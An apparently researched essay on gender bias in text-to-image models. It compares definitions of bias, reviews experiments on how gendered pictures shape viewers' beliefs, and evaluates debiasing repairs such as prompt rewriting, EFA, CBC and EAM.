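4. A systematic change without a reason is a bias.

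Chakraborty and colleagues give the view an exact form. Their "depiction bias" for a job is

β = E[φ(picture of the woman) − φ(picture of the man)]

Here φ lists visible facts that the prompt leaves open, such as pose, gaze, expression, clothes and held objects, and E is the average over many seeds. A model is biased if β is not zero. Taken literally, this definition makes every model biased, because some tiny difference will always remain.

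The difference view needs no list of stereotypes, and it covers the dress, the kitchen, the smile, the instrument and the stone building. But a gender word carries information about other things. Far more women than men wear dresses, so "a woman at a party" makes a dress more likely without mentioning one. The case for calling the difference a bias is much stronger for the stone building, since being a man gives nobody an obvious reason to stand in front of one. This is awkward for the view, because people are least likely to mind a change in the building.

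The "stereotype view" is narrower:

1. A stereotype is a widely shared belief about what women and men are like or ought to do.
2. A model that adds a stereotypical detail without being asked repeats that belief.
3. A detail that matches no such belief repeats nothing.
4. Only differences that follow a stereotype are therefore biases.

On this view, the kitchen and the smile are biases, but the stone building isn't. Whether the instrument is a bias depends on which instruments the woman and the man are given. A flute for the woman and drums for the man would follow a stereotype, but an oboe and a clarinet probably wouldn't. The dress is also a bias, since people expect women to wear dresses, although many would call that expectation harmless.

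This view also excludes reversed stereotypes. If a model put men in kitchens three times as often as women, the gender word would have a large effect, but the difference would not count as bias under the stereotype view. Researchers also need to know whose stereotypes to use, because stereotypes vary between countries and change over time. Finally, pictures can suggest new beliefs. If stone buildings appeared only behind men in millions of pictures, viewers might come to associate stone buildings with men.

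Some researchers start from harm instead. In their survey, Wan and colleagues write that definitions of bias should be grounded in social harms. They distinguish representational harm, such as pictures that spread a stereotype or leave a group out, from allocational harm, which affects what people receive or how institutions treat them. The "harm view" then needs only two premises:

1. A bias is objectionable because it wrongs somebody or makes somebody worse off.
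2. Some differences between pictures of women and men do neither.

If "bias" means something objectionable, harmless differences between images of women and men are not biases. But whether a difference is harmful depends on how people use the images. A woman in a kitchen is unremarkable in a leaflet about cooking, but a schoolbook that shows nearly all its women in kitchens may influence what children expect of women. A model could therefore be biased in one use and unbiased in another, even if its output is the same. Harm can also occur without a difference, for example if a model sexualises women and men equally.

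The harm view depends heavily on evidence about viewers, as the difference in smiling illustrates. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) found that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 drew women as younger and happier, and men as older, with more neutral or angry expressions. It warns that such pictures may make women seem more submissive and less competent. This is plausible, but the paper bases its prediction about viewers on an analysis of pictures.

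| Change when "man" becomes "woman" | Difference view | Stereotype view | Harm view |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dresses | bias | bias | rarely, unless women hardly ever wear anything else |
| More kitchens | bias | bias | plausible in a schoolbook, unlikely in a cookery leaflet |
| More smiles | bias | bias | if smiling makes women seem less competent |
| A different instrument | bias | depends on the instruments | possible in pictures that introduce children to music |
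| Fewer stone buildings | bias | no bias | no obvious harm |

The difference view helps researchers decide what to measure, because they can apply it before they know which differences will turn up. But it is a poor guide to which differences are objectionable, because it treats the stone building and the kitchen alike.

### Measuring without judging

Wu and colleagues use the difference view in this limited way. They worry more about kitchens than about dresses, but their method is meant to report significant disparities "regardless of whether they are deemed problematic". Their reasons are that objects aren't equally distributed in the real world or across cultures, and that not every gender disparity is a problem. They leave it to other researchers to assess particular associations in their cultural context.

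This restraint has practical advantages. A researcher who counted only known stereotypes would probably not have looked for cotton candy or dirt fields, both of which appeared more often with women in some sets of pictures. Readers who disagree about dresses can draw their own conclusions from the same counts, whereas a score that covered only "problematic" objects would depend on the researchers' opinions.

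The objection is that "bias" sounds like a criticism, so a reader who sees a "bias score" of 1 for stone buildings will assume that something is wrong with the model. One can reply that the word also has a neutral, statistical sense, as when a coin is biased towards heads. Other papers also use it this way, such as *T2IAT* (2023), which describes the results of its association test as biases "ranging from morally neutral to demographically sensitive".

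However, Wu and colleagues don't keep to the neutral sense of "bias". They open their paper with social biases and stereotypes, and they recommend that developers "debias" text embeddings to obtain "more equitable representations". They are therefore treating the measured disparities as faults, though nobody has yet sorted the harmless ones from the rest. So the objection to the name is fair, but it doesn't undermine the method.

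The measurement would still involve some judgement under a neutral name, such as Zhang and colleagues' "difference". Researchers compare "woman" with "man", rather than "tall person" with "short person", because they already think gender differences matter. They also choose what to count, for example aprons but not posture.

### Where the person ends

One way to avoid listing stereotypes is to require that only the person changes. The kitchen, the instrument and the stone building would then have to stay the same. But it is unclear whether the dress and the smile could change, since they are part of how the person looks. The survey by Wu and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because its definition of context gives only "background, objects" as examples.

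To measure depiction bias, Chakraborty and colleagues had to draw a line. They sorted visible features into three layers before analysing any results:

| Layer | Features | Does a difference count as bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | hair length, facial hair, cosmetics | no, because it shows the requested gender |
| Presentation | expression, clothes, jewellery | yes |
| Structure | activity, gaze, posture, framing, objects | yes |

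A beard or long hair can help viewers recognise the gender the user requested, so treating these features differently from a kitchen is reasonable. The exact boundary is harder to defend. If a model gives women lipstick and earrings, the earrings count as bias and the lipstick doesn't, although both are customs that many women don't follow.

Clothes raise a more serious problem. To close the gap for dresses completely, a model would have to draw them equally often on women and men, or not at all. Dropping dresses would remove one way many people express their gender. A trans woman, for instance, may want her clothes in a picture to show her gender. If clothes, hair and make-up all had to be the same for both gender words, only the face and body could show a difference, so a rule intended to prevent stereotypes would tie gender to anatomy.

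A possible compromise is to not count features as bias if viewers need them to recognise the requested gender. A dress might be exempt for a small figure in the distance but not for a portrait. This works only if the exemption is limited to features without which viewers could not recognise the gender, because almost anything can become a clue. If kitchens appear mostly with women, people may use a kitchen to guess that a blurred figure is a woman, even though the kitchen is not part of her gender.

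Looking at the variety within each gender also helps. Suppose one model puts 30 per cent of women in dresses and another puts 95 per cent, while both put 2 per cent of men in dresses. Both models have a large gap between women and men, but only the second shows almost all women in dresses. One can object to that lack of variety without wanting men and women to be shown in dresses equally often.

### The same skew in different uses

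*Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops the harm view into a framework for auditing image models. Two of the four researchers, Yankun Wu and Noa Garcia, also wrote the survey that defines the two biases. The framework's main claim is that the same skew can matter more or less depending on where people use the images.

Luna and colleagues base their three example uses on the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. Police sketches are high-risk, pictures for media and health information are limited-risk, and classroom illustrations and game art are minimal-risk. If a model draws a man whenever the prompt mentions only "a person", a game may end up with a dull set of characters. In a police sketch, the same default could direct an investigation towards the wrong suspect. For police sketches, Luna and colleagues therefore recommend several kinds of evidence and repeated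 tests with different seeds and wordings, while a count of women and men may be enough to start with for classroom illustrations.

An auditor records the use, the expected problem, the possible harms and the chosen tests on a form called a THUMB card. The harms are hypotheses, and Luna and colleagues say they don't infer real harm from a metric alone. A researcher can therefore measure a difference first and investigate its effects later, which avoids a weakness of the harm view.

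The framework sorts 38 evaluation methods from earlier papers into three categories. Twenty-eight use "gender prediction", classifying the people in the pictures as women or men and then comparing the counts. Three use "embedding similarity", which compares numerical representations of pictures. The other seven are "downstream task" methods, which include detectors of sexual content, checks of how well pictures match their prompts, and a test of human viewers.

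These categories don't match the two definitions. Gender prediction can measure either context-to-gender bias or how well a model follows the gender word. The catalogue lists the Stable Diffusion study by Wu and colleagues under embedding similarity for its picture similarities and under downstream tasks for its object counts. No other study there counts objects, so a reader who looked only at the largest category would learn almost nothing about kitchens or stone buildings.

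The five types of harm overlap with the definitions more closely, but they don't replace them either:

| Harm in the framework | What it covers | Relation to the two definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | who appears and who is missing | mostly context-to-gender bias |
| Stereotyping | links between gender and roles, traits or visual details | either bias |
| Dignitary | demeaning or sexualised pictures | gender-to-context bias if one gender is affected more |
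| Quality of service | worse results for one gender | often neither |
| Downstream allocative impact | effects on decisions, opportunities and beliefs | a possible consequence of either |

The smile can fall under two of these headings. If a model adds it to "a female teacher" but not to "a male teacher", it may be a stereotyping harm. If the prompt asks for "a female teacher, no smile" and the woman smiles anyway, Luna and colleagues count it as a quality-of-service harm, because the model follows the instruction less well for women. The stone building fits none of the headings unless someone can explain what harm it does.

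The framework leaves it unclear what counts as part of the person, as the case of make-up shows. Luna and colleagues list make-up, flattering camera angles and filters as examples of objectification in a picture of a female doctor. Chakraborty and colleagues exempt cosmetics as a sign of the requested gender. An auditor who used both approaches would therefore treat the same lipstick as both a possible harm and a correct response to the prompt.

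The claim that use matters is convincing, but the legal risk levels are only a rough guide to how much it matters. Classroom pictures are in the lowest risk category, although children may see them for years and have few other sources of information about a job. Luna and colleagues accept that such pictures can influence expectations, and recommend stricter checks if a system moves to a more consequential use. They also say the complete procedure still needs testing with developers, auditors and policymakers.

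### Do gendered pictures change what viewers believe?

The harm view and the last row of the framework both depend on how pictures affect the people who see them. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested this with ordinary search results in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, of whom 423 completed the task. One group searched Google Images for pictures of 22 occupations, another searched Google News for descriptions of them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 for women to 1 for men.

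The researchers compared the strength of these associations, ignoring their direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations were only 0.06 stronger in the picture group than in either of the others, although the pictures that participants found were 0.42 more gendered than the texts on a similar scale. The effect was larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 after participants read texts and −0.62 after they looked at pictures.

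Participants also took an implicit association test, which measured how strongly they associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group scored 0.11 higher than the control group and 0.05 higher than the text group, but the second difference was not significant. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive and put more weight on the ratings.

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) showed participants six AI-generated pictures of accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors, then asked them to estimate men's share of the profession in the United States. Participants who saw six men gave higher estimates than people who saw no pictures, and those who saw three men and three women gave lower ones. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist made no significant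 difference.

Participants had to state the perceived gender of each person just before giving their estimate, which may have drawn their attention to the gender mix and made the effect larger than it would be in everyday life. The study also describes lower estimates as less biased, though they are not always more accurate.

The largest experiments give weaker support for an effect. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 1,881 participants in total. Most participants used what they believed was a prototype image generator. It showed four pictures for each of 12 occupations, six stereotypically male and six stereotypically female, and the researchers set how many women and men appeared. An implicit association test then measured how strongly participants linked men, rather than women, with brilliance. The table gives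 the average scores, where a higher score means a stronger link between men and brilliance.

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
| Pictures without occupations, such as a bird or a DVD | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Only the stereotypical gender | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of four with the stereotypical gender | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
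| Only the opposite gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures did not increase implicit bias. Sim and colleagues suggest that the bias was already strong and the exposure too short to add to it. Their data are still compatible with a small increase, of up to 0.16 standard deviations in the group that saw only the stereotypical gender.

Pictures that reversed the stereotypes, such as female physicists and male nurses, reduced implicit bias by 0.29 standard deviations in Study 1. In Study 2 the reduction was 0.21 compared with people who had seen no pictures, but a non-significant 0.13 compared with people who had seen pictures of birds and DVDs. In Study 3 there was no reduction. The average reduction across the three comparisons with the bird-and-DVD groups was about 0.11, just short of significance. The pictures had no significant effect on participants' stated beliefs about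 gender and brilliance in Study 1.

This work offers some evidence that pictures reversing stereotypes can weaken viewers' implicit bias, but not that stereotypical pictures strengthen it. Luna and colleagues cite it more broadly, as evidence that generated pictures affect implicit bias. Few people wanted reversed stereotypes. When Sim and colleagues asked which gender mix an image generator should show, 44 per cent of participants chose the real proportions, 32 per cent equal numbers, and 4 per cent more women than men if that helped to reduce inequality.

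These occupational experiments all varied who appeared in the pictures, so they test possible effects of context-to-gender bias. They don't show how viewers are affected when women appear in kitchens, smile more or pose while men work. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, in which participants saw six generated pictures of Middle Eastern women. Participants gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern women wear a head covering when all six women wore one. When only three did, the estimates were lower than those of people who had seen no pictures. What women wear in pictures can therefore change beliefs about a group of women, at least for a few minutes. To test the effect of gender-to-context bias itself, researchers could show some people pictures in which the man works and the woman poses, show others pictures in which both work, and ask each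 group how competent the women seem.

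## What a repair for one bias does to the other

Most repairs for image models try to balance the numbers of women and men in pictures generated from gender-neutral prompts. They can leave the rest of the picture equally gendered or make it more so. Similarly, Equalizer reduced wrong gender words in captions but made other words more stereotyped.

### Adding a gender word to the prompt

The simplest repair for context-to-gender bias is to change "a person at home" to "a woman at home" half the time and "a man at home" the other half, without telling the user. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a broader version. In ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 turned vague requests into detailed prompts, and OpenAI tuned GPT-4's instructions to make it describe more diverse people when the user hadn't specified them. OpenAI then tested whether the rewriting added gender and race to the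 right prompts, and in what proportions. The tests didn't cover the people's surroundings. According to Microsoft's developer documentation page *Prompt transformation*, customers who used DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's cloud service couldn't turn the rewriting off.

Inserting a gender word makes the shares of women and men equal, but every picture now comes from a gendered prompt and carries whatever gender-to-context bias the model has. In the earlier invented example, a neutral prompt produces 10 per cent women, and kitchens appear with 60 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men. A hundred pictures therefore include 6 women and 18 men in kitchens before the repair, and 30 women and 10 men after it. The two rates still differ by 40 percentage points, but women have gone from a quarter of the people in kitchens to three quarters.

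The association also becomes stronger across the whole set of pictures. If *p* is the share of women and D the gap in kitchen rates, the covariance between a picture showing a woman and showing a kitchen is

*p*(1 − *p*)D

This rises from 0.036 to 0.10 in the example. For any given D, it is largest when *p* is one half, which is the repair's target.

The effect could be worse if pictures from neutral prompts aren't a mixture of those from gendered prompts. A model might place women and men in kitchens equally often when the prompt is neutral, but place 60 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men there when the prompt names a gender. Adding a gender word to a neutral prompt would then create a gap that the user wouldn't otherwise have seen.

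This argument is an inference, because no study discussed here has compared the surroundings of women and men before and after such a repair. Chakraborty and colleagues come closest, with pairs of pictures that support the main premise, but they didn't start from neutral prompts and insert the gender words. A direct test would sort the pictures generated from neutral prompts by perceived gender, then check whether the difference between women's and men's surroundings changes after gender words are inserted.

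Real rewriting systems also add much more than a gender word. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) reports that rewritten prompts averaged almost four sentences and often specified gender, race, ethnicity and age. In the two rewritten doctor prompts that Hammad and Sowah published, the woman has an expression of "gentle concern and genuine compassion", while the man has a gentle smile and "a glint of determination in his eyes". Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they show that the language model may add gendered details. The language model could also reduce the gap by specifying the same kinds of room for women and men, which would leave less for the image model to fill in.

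### When the correction goes too far

Hammad and Sowah suspect that prompt rewriting explains why DALL-E 3 drew mostly women for 28 of their 30 prompts. Women made up 73 per cent of its pilots and 83 per cent of its astronauts. The other three models drew mostly men as pilots, so the repair in DALL-E 3 seems to have overshot, replacing one imbalance with the opposite one.

The repair may not explain the surplus of women. OpenAI reports that in an early trial, before it tuned the rewriting for diversity, the people in DALL-E 3's pictures were already mostly white, young and female. The trial used whatever prompts people entered, so we can't infer the default for pilots or surgeons from it. We would need to know what the model drew before the repair to attribute the surplus to it.

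The numbers do put a limit on what even-handed rewriting could have done. Suppose the rewriting named a gender in a share *q* of the prompts, choosing women and men equally often, and the image model always followed it. If *d* is the share of women in the remaining pictures, the overall share is

*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*d*

Women were 82 per cent of the surgeons and *d* can't exceed 1, so *q* can't exceed 0.36 if the system chose women and men equally often. If it named a gender in more than about a third of the surgeon prompts, it must have chosen women more often. This limit is rough because there were only 50 pictures, but researchers could have checked directly how often the system named each gender, since the developer interface returned each rewritten prompt with its picture.

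A correction can also affect prompts that don't need it, as happened with Gemini's historical pictures. OpenAI reports that early versions of its prompt rewriting sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

These findings describe an older product. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a new approach to image generation that is built into GPT-4o, and Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 from its service in March 2026.

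### Changing the model or steering it

Other repairs don't change the prompt. Developers can fine-tune the model (train it further) until the share of women in its pictures approaches a target. They can also edit some of its weights directly, or shift the text embedding or the internal activations while the model generates a picture. These methods usually target context-to-gender bias.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, tested what such repairs do to the background. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 160 pictures for each of 36 occupations, and compared each repaired picture with the original from the same seed. One set of prompts named only the occupation, and the other added a fitting setting. In the table, imbalance is the gap between the shares of women and men, averaged over occupations. Background change is the visual difference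 outside the person, measured with LPIPS.

| Method | Imbalance, occupation only | Background change | Imbalance, with setting | Background change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.71 | – | 0.71 | – |
| Concept Algebra | 0.59 | 0.117 | 0.69 | 0.185 |
| Fine-tuned text encoder | 0.48 | 0.117 | 0.56 | 0.161 |
| UCE (edited attention weights) | 0.34 | 0.137 | 0.49 | 0.220 |
| Interpret Diffusion (steered activations) | 0.26 | 0.229 | 0.31 | 0.321 |
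| EFA | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.06 | 0.049 |

Of the first four repairs, those that achieved better balance mostly changed the background more. On about 15,000 prompts for pictures without people, UCE and Interpret Diffusion changed the output far more than fine-tuning did, and EFA hardly changed it.

EFA ("Entanglement-Free Attention") is Park and colleagues' own method. It picks a gender at random for each picture and adds it through cross-attention. Ordinary cross-attention calculates softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, where *Q* comes from the picture in progress, *K* and *V* come from the prompt, and *d* here is the length of the vectors. EFA changes this to

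softmax([*QK*ᵀ/√*d*, *a*]) [*V*, *V*₉]

*V*₉ represents the chosen gender, and a small network predicts the weights *a*, which determine where in the picture to add it. In training, a mask marks the person, and a penalty discourages the network from adding gender anywhere else.

Gender-to-context bias is a difference between the backgrounds given to women and to men, so it can't be measured by how much a repair changes backgrounds. A repair could replace every background at random without giving women and men different ones, or change only a few but add kitchens only to images of women. Park and colleagues didn't compare the repaired images of women with those of men. Their most worrying example concerns race. When older methods changed the man's race in "a successful man with his house", some also made the house look run-down.

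A repair that really changed only the person would, however, remove both biases from neutral prompts. The room would depend on the seed and the gender on a separate random choice, so the two would be unrelated. With the invented kitchen rates, the methods compare like this:

| Repair | Women | Kitchens with women | Kitchens with men | Kitchens overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 20% | 24% |
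| Insert a gender word | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Change only the person | 50% | 24% | 24% | 24% |

EFA comes close to the last row for the background. Its mask covers the whole person, so it doesn't protect clothes in the same way. The gap between explicitly gendered prompts also remains, so EFA doesn't help a user who asks for "a woman at home".

The evidence for other methods of this kind is thinner. *FairImagen* (2025), which alters text embeddings, reports that stronger correction can change the background and style of pictures of a CEO. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its method keeps the clothes, background and pose. However, its evidence is selected pictures, and only the nurse example concerns gender. Steering in IMPLICIT-Bench also made pictures match their prompts less closely.

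Filtering training data can involve a similar conflict, because strict filters can reduce the number of pictures of women, while looser ones may let in more sexualised pictures of them. OpenAI found that its filters for sexual content removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, so it relaxed the broad filters to make the model less biased against drawing women. But early versions of DALL-E 3 produced suggestive pictures, especially of women, from harmless prompts, and OpenAI had to add safeguards against them.

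### Prompts with several objects

A method that balances gender in images of "an assistant" may fail for "an assistant wearing a pink hat", because the hat also carries gender associations. Li, Chang and Chen tested this in *How Bias Binds* (AAAI-26), using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 36 occupations, 200 images for each, and additions such as a coloured hat or a briefcase.

They first define a "bias adherence score", or BA-Score, for the main word in a prompt, such as "assistant". For each gender *k*, they calculate

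*B*ₖ = Σ(context words) *e*ᵢ / Σ(all words) *e*ᵢ, with *e*ᵢ = exp([cos(*m*, *c*ᵢ) + cos(*g*ₖ, *c*ᵢ)] / τ)

Here *m* is the embedding of the main word, *c*ᵢ is the embedding of each selected word, and *g*ₖ is an average embedding for pictures of one gender. The constant τ controls how much the closest words dominate. *B*ₖ is the share of the association that comes from words such as "pink" and "hat" rather than from "assistant". The BA-Score is the larger of the two distances between *B*ₖ and 0.5.

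This is an odd measure of gender bias, because 0.5 means that the context words and the main word contribute equally, not that women and men are equally likely. If *B*ₖ were 0.8 for both genders, the score would be 0.3 even though neither gender was favoured. The score also depends on the number of words. If all the words are equally similar, one main word and one context word give a score of 0, but one main word and four context words give 0.3.

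The score is more useful as a starting point for their repair, context bias control (CBC). CBC removes the part of a word's embedding that points towards a gender *s*:

*c*\* = *c* − (⟨*c*, *s*⟩ / ⟨*s*, *s*⟩) *s*

During denoising, the method checks which gender the image is moving towards and adds back some of the removed part for the other gender. Without the BA-Score to set the starting point, the remaining imbalance rose from 0.04 to 0.16.

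The next table gives averages over the occupations. An imbalance of 0 means equal shares. Prompt match is an automatic score for how well the picture fits its prompt, and higher is better.

| Method | Imbalance, occupation only | Prompt match | Imbalance, with added objects | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| SelfDisc | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| DGDebias | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
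| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| CBC | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

Li and colleagues conclude that methods made for single subjects fail when the prompt contains more objects. This is clear for some occupations. DGDebias nearly balanced the genders of CEOs, with an imbalance of 0.04, but adding objects raised it to 0.61. With SelfDisc, the imbalance for mechanics rose from 0.09 to 0.42. On average, though, both methods did almost as badly without the added objects, so much of their failure has another cause. FairQueue balanced the genders with and without the added objects, but many of its pictures lost the recognisable features of the job.

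CBC and FairQueue achieve the same balance, so CBC's main advantage is that its pictures fit the prompt. On a score that combines balance and prompt match, CBC reached 0.75 with added objects and FairQueue 0.60. CBC can still damage a picture if it removes too much. When Li and colleagues took the "woman" component out of both "an assistant" and "a pink hat", the model drew a hat and no person.

They didn't measure gender-to-context bias. Prompt match falls if the pink hat is missing, but not if women wear it in a field and men wear it in an office. They noticed that assistants in pink hats often appeared outdoors, perhaps because such hats are rare in offices, but didn't compare women with men.

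### Repairing the scene

Chakraborty and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. Their method, Early Attribute Marginalization (EAM), targets gender-to-context bias in prompts that already name a gender. Because a model settles the layout early, EAM uses the average of its predictions for "man" and "woman" in the first *K* denoising steps:

*v* = ½*v*(man) + ½*v*(woman)

It then follows only the requested gender. *K* ranged from 6 of 28 steps to 20 of 50, depending on the model. The table compares EAM with other methods across four models. The middle column shows how much of the differences in activity, posture, framing and objects remained. These differences appear only when the prompt names a job.

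| Method | Gap remaining | Requested gender shown |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction added to the prompt | 82–86% | 97–100% |
| Neutral prompt in the early steps | 61–69% | 89–91% |
| One fixed gender in the early steps | 55–63% | 76–82% |
| Fair Diffusion | 71–129% | 95–99% |
| EAM | 28–42% | 95–100% |

Fair Diffusion steers each picture away from features that the user lists, here the ones most associated with the requested gender. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, it overcorrected gender-to-context bias, reversing some gender differences and leaving a gap 129 per cent as large as the original. An overall score for stereotyped depiction still fell from 0.42 to 0.02, because opposite differences cancel out in that score.

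EAM narrowed the gap in activity. The share of women shown at work rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and the share of men fell by 2 to 6 points. EAM did much less to narrow the gaps in expression, clothes and jewellery, which take shape later in generation, and the share of pairs in which only the woman wore jewellery grew slightly. It may also make women harder to recognise as women. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a second vision-language model classified the gender as unclear in 13 per cent of pictures of women before the repair and 21 per cent after it.

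EAM doesn't affect context-to-gender bias because it needs a gender in the request. A developer could combine it with a randomly inserted gender word, which would balance the shares of men and women and reduce the difference between their scenes. If the gap for kitchens shrank in the same proportion as the average feature's in the table, it would fall from 40 points to between 11 and 17. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test this combination.

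### Asking users to be more specific

Wu and colleagues advise users to name the gender if they want a balanced set of pictures, and to name more objects if they want fewer differences between women and men. Naming the gender addresses context-to-gender bias as long as the model follows the gender word. It has the same drawback as silent insertion, but the user knows the word is there.

The second addresses gender-to-context bias and rests on the finding that objects in the prompt mostly appeared equally often for both genders. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether longer prompts reduce the overall difference, though. A named object can also look different depending on the gender in the prompt. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) examined 8,000 pictures of objects from five models and found that demographic words changed the objects' appearance. In one case, all the laptops for women were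 rose gold. Counting objects would miss this difference if every woman and every man had a laptop.

Naming objects can also change the balance of women and men if the prompt leaves the gender open. In tests by Li and colleagues, adding "carrying a briefcase" made the shares of women and men more equal for secretaries, while "wearing a scarf" raised the imbalance for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9. Users who name objects therefore need to state the gender as well.

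Naming a place is not enough either. Kolli and colleagues found that a new setting mainly changed the composition and camera framing, while a job's typical clothes and tools often stayed the same. A user who wants pictures of a woman and a man doing the same work in the same clothes has to specify the work and the clothes in both prompts, and then check the results.
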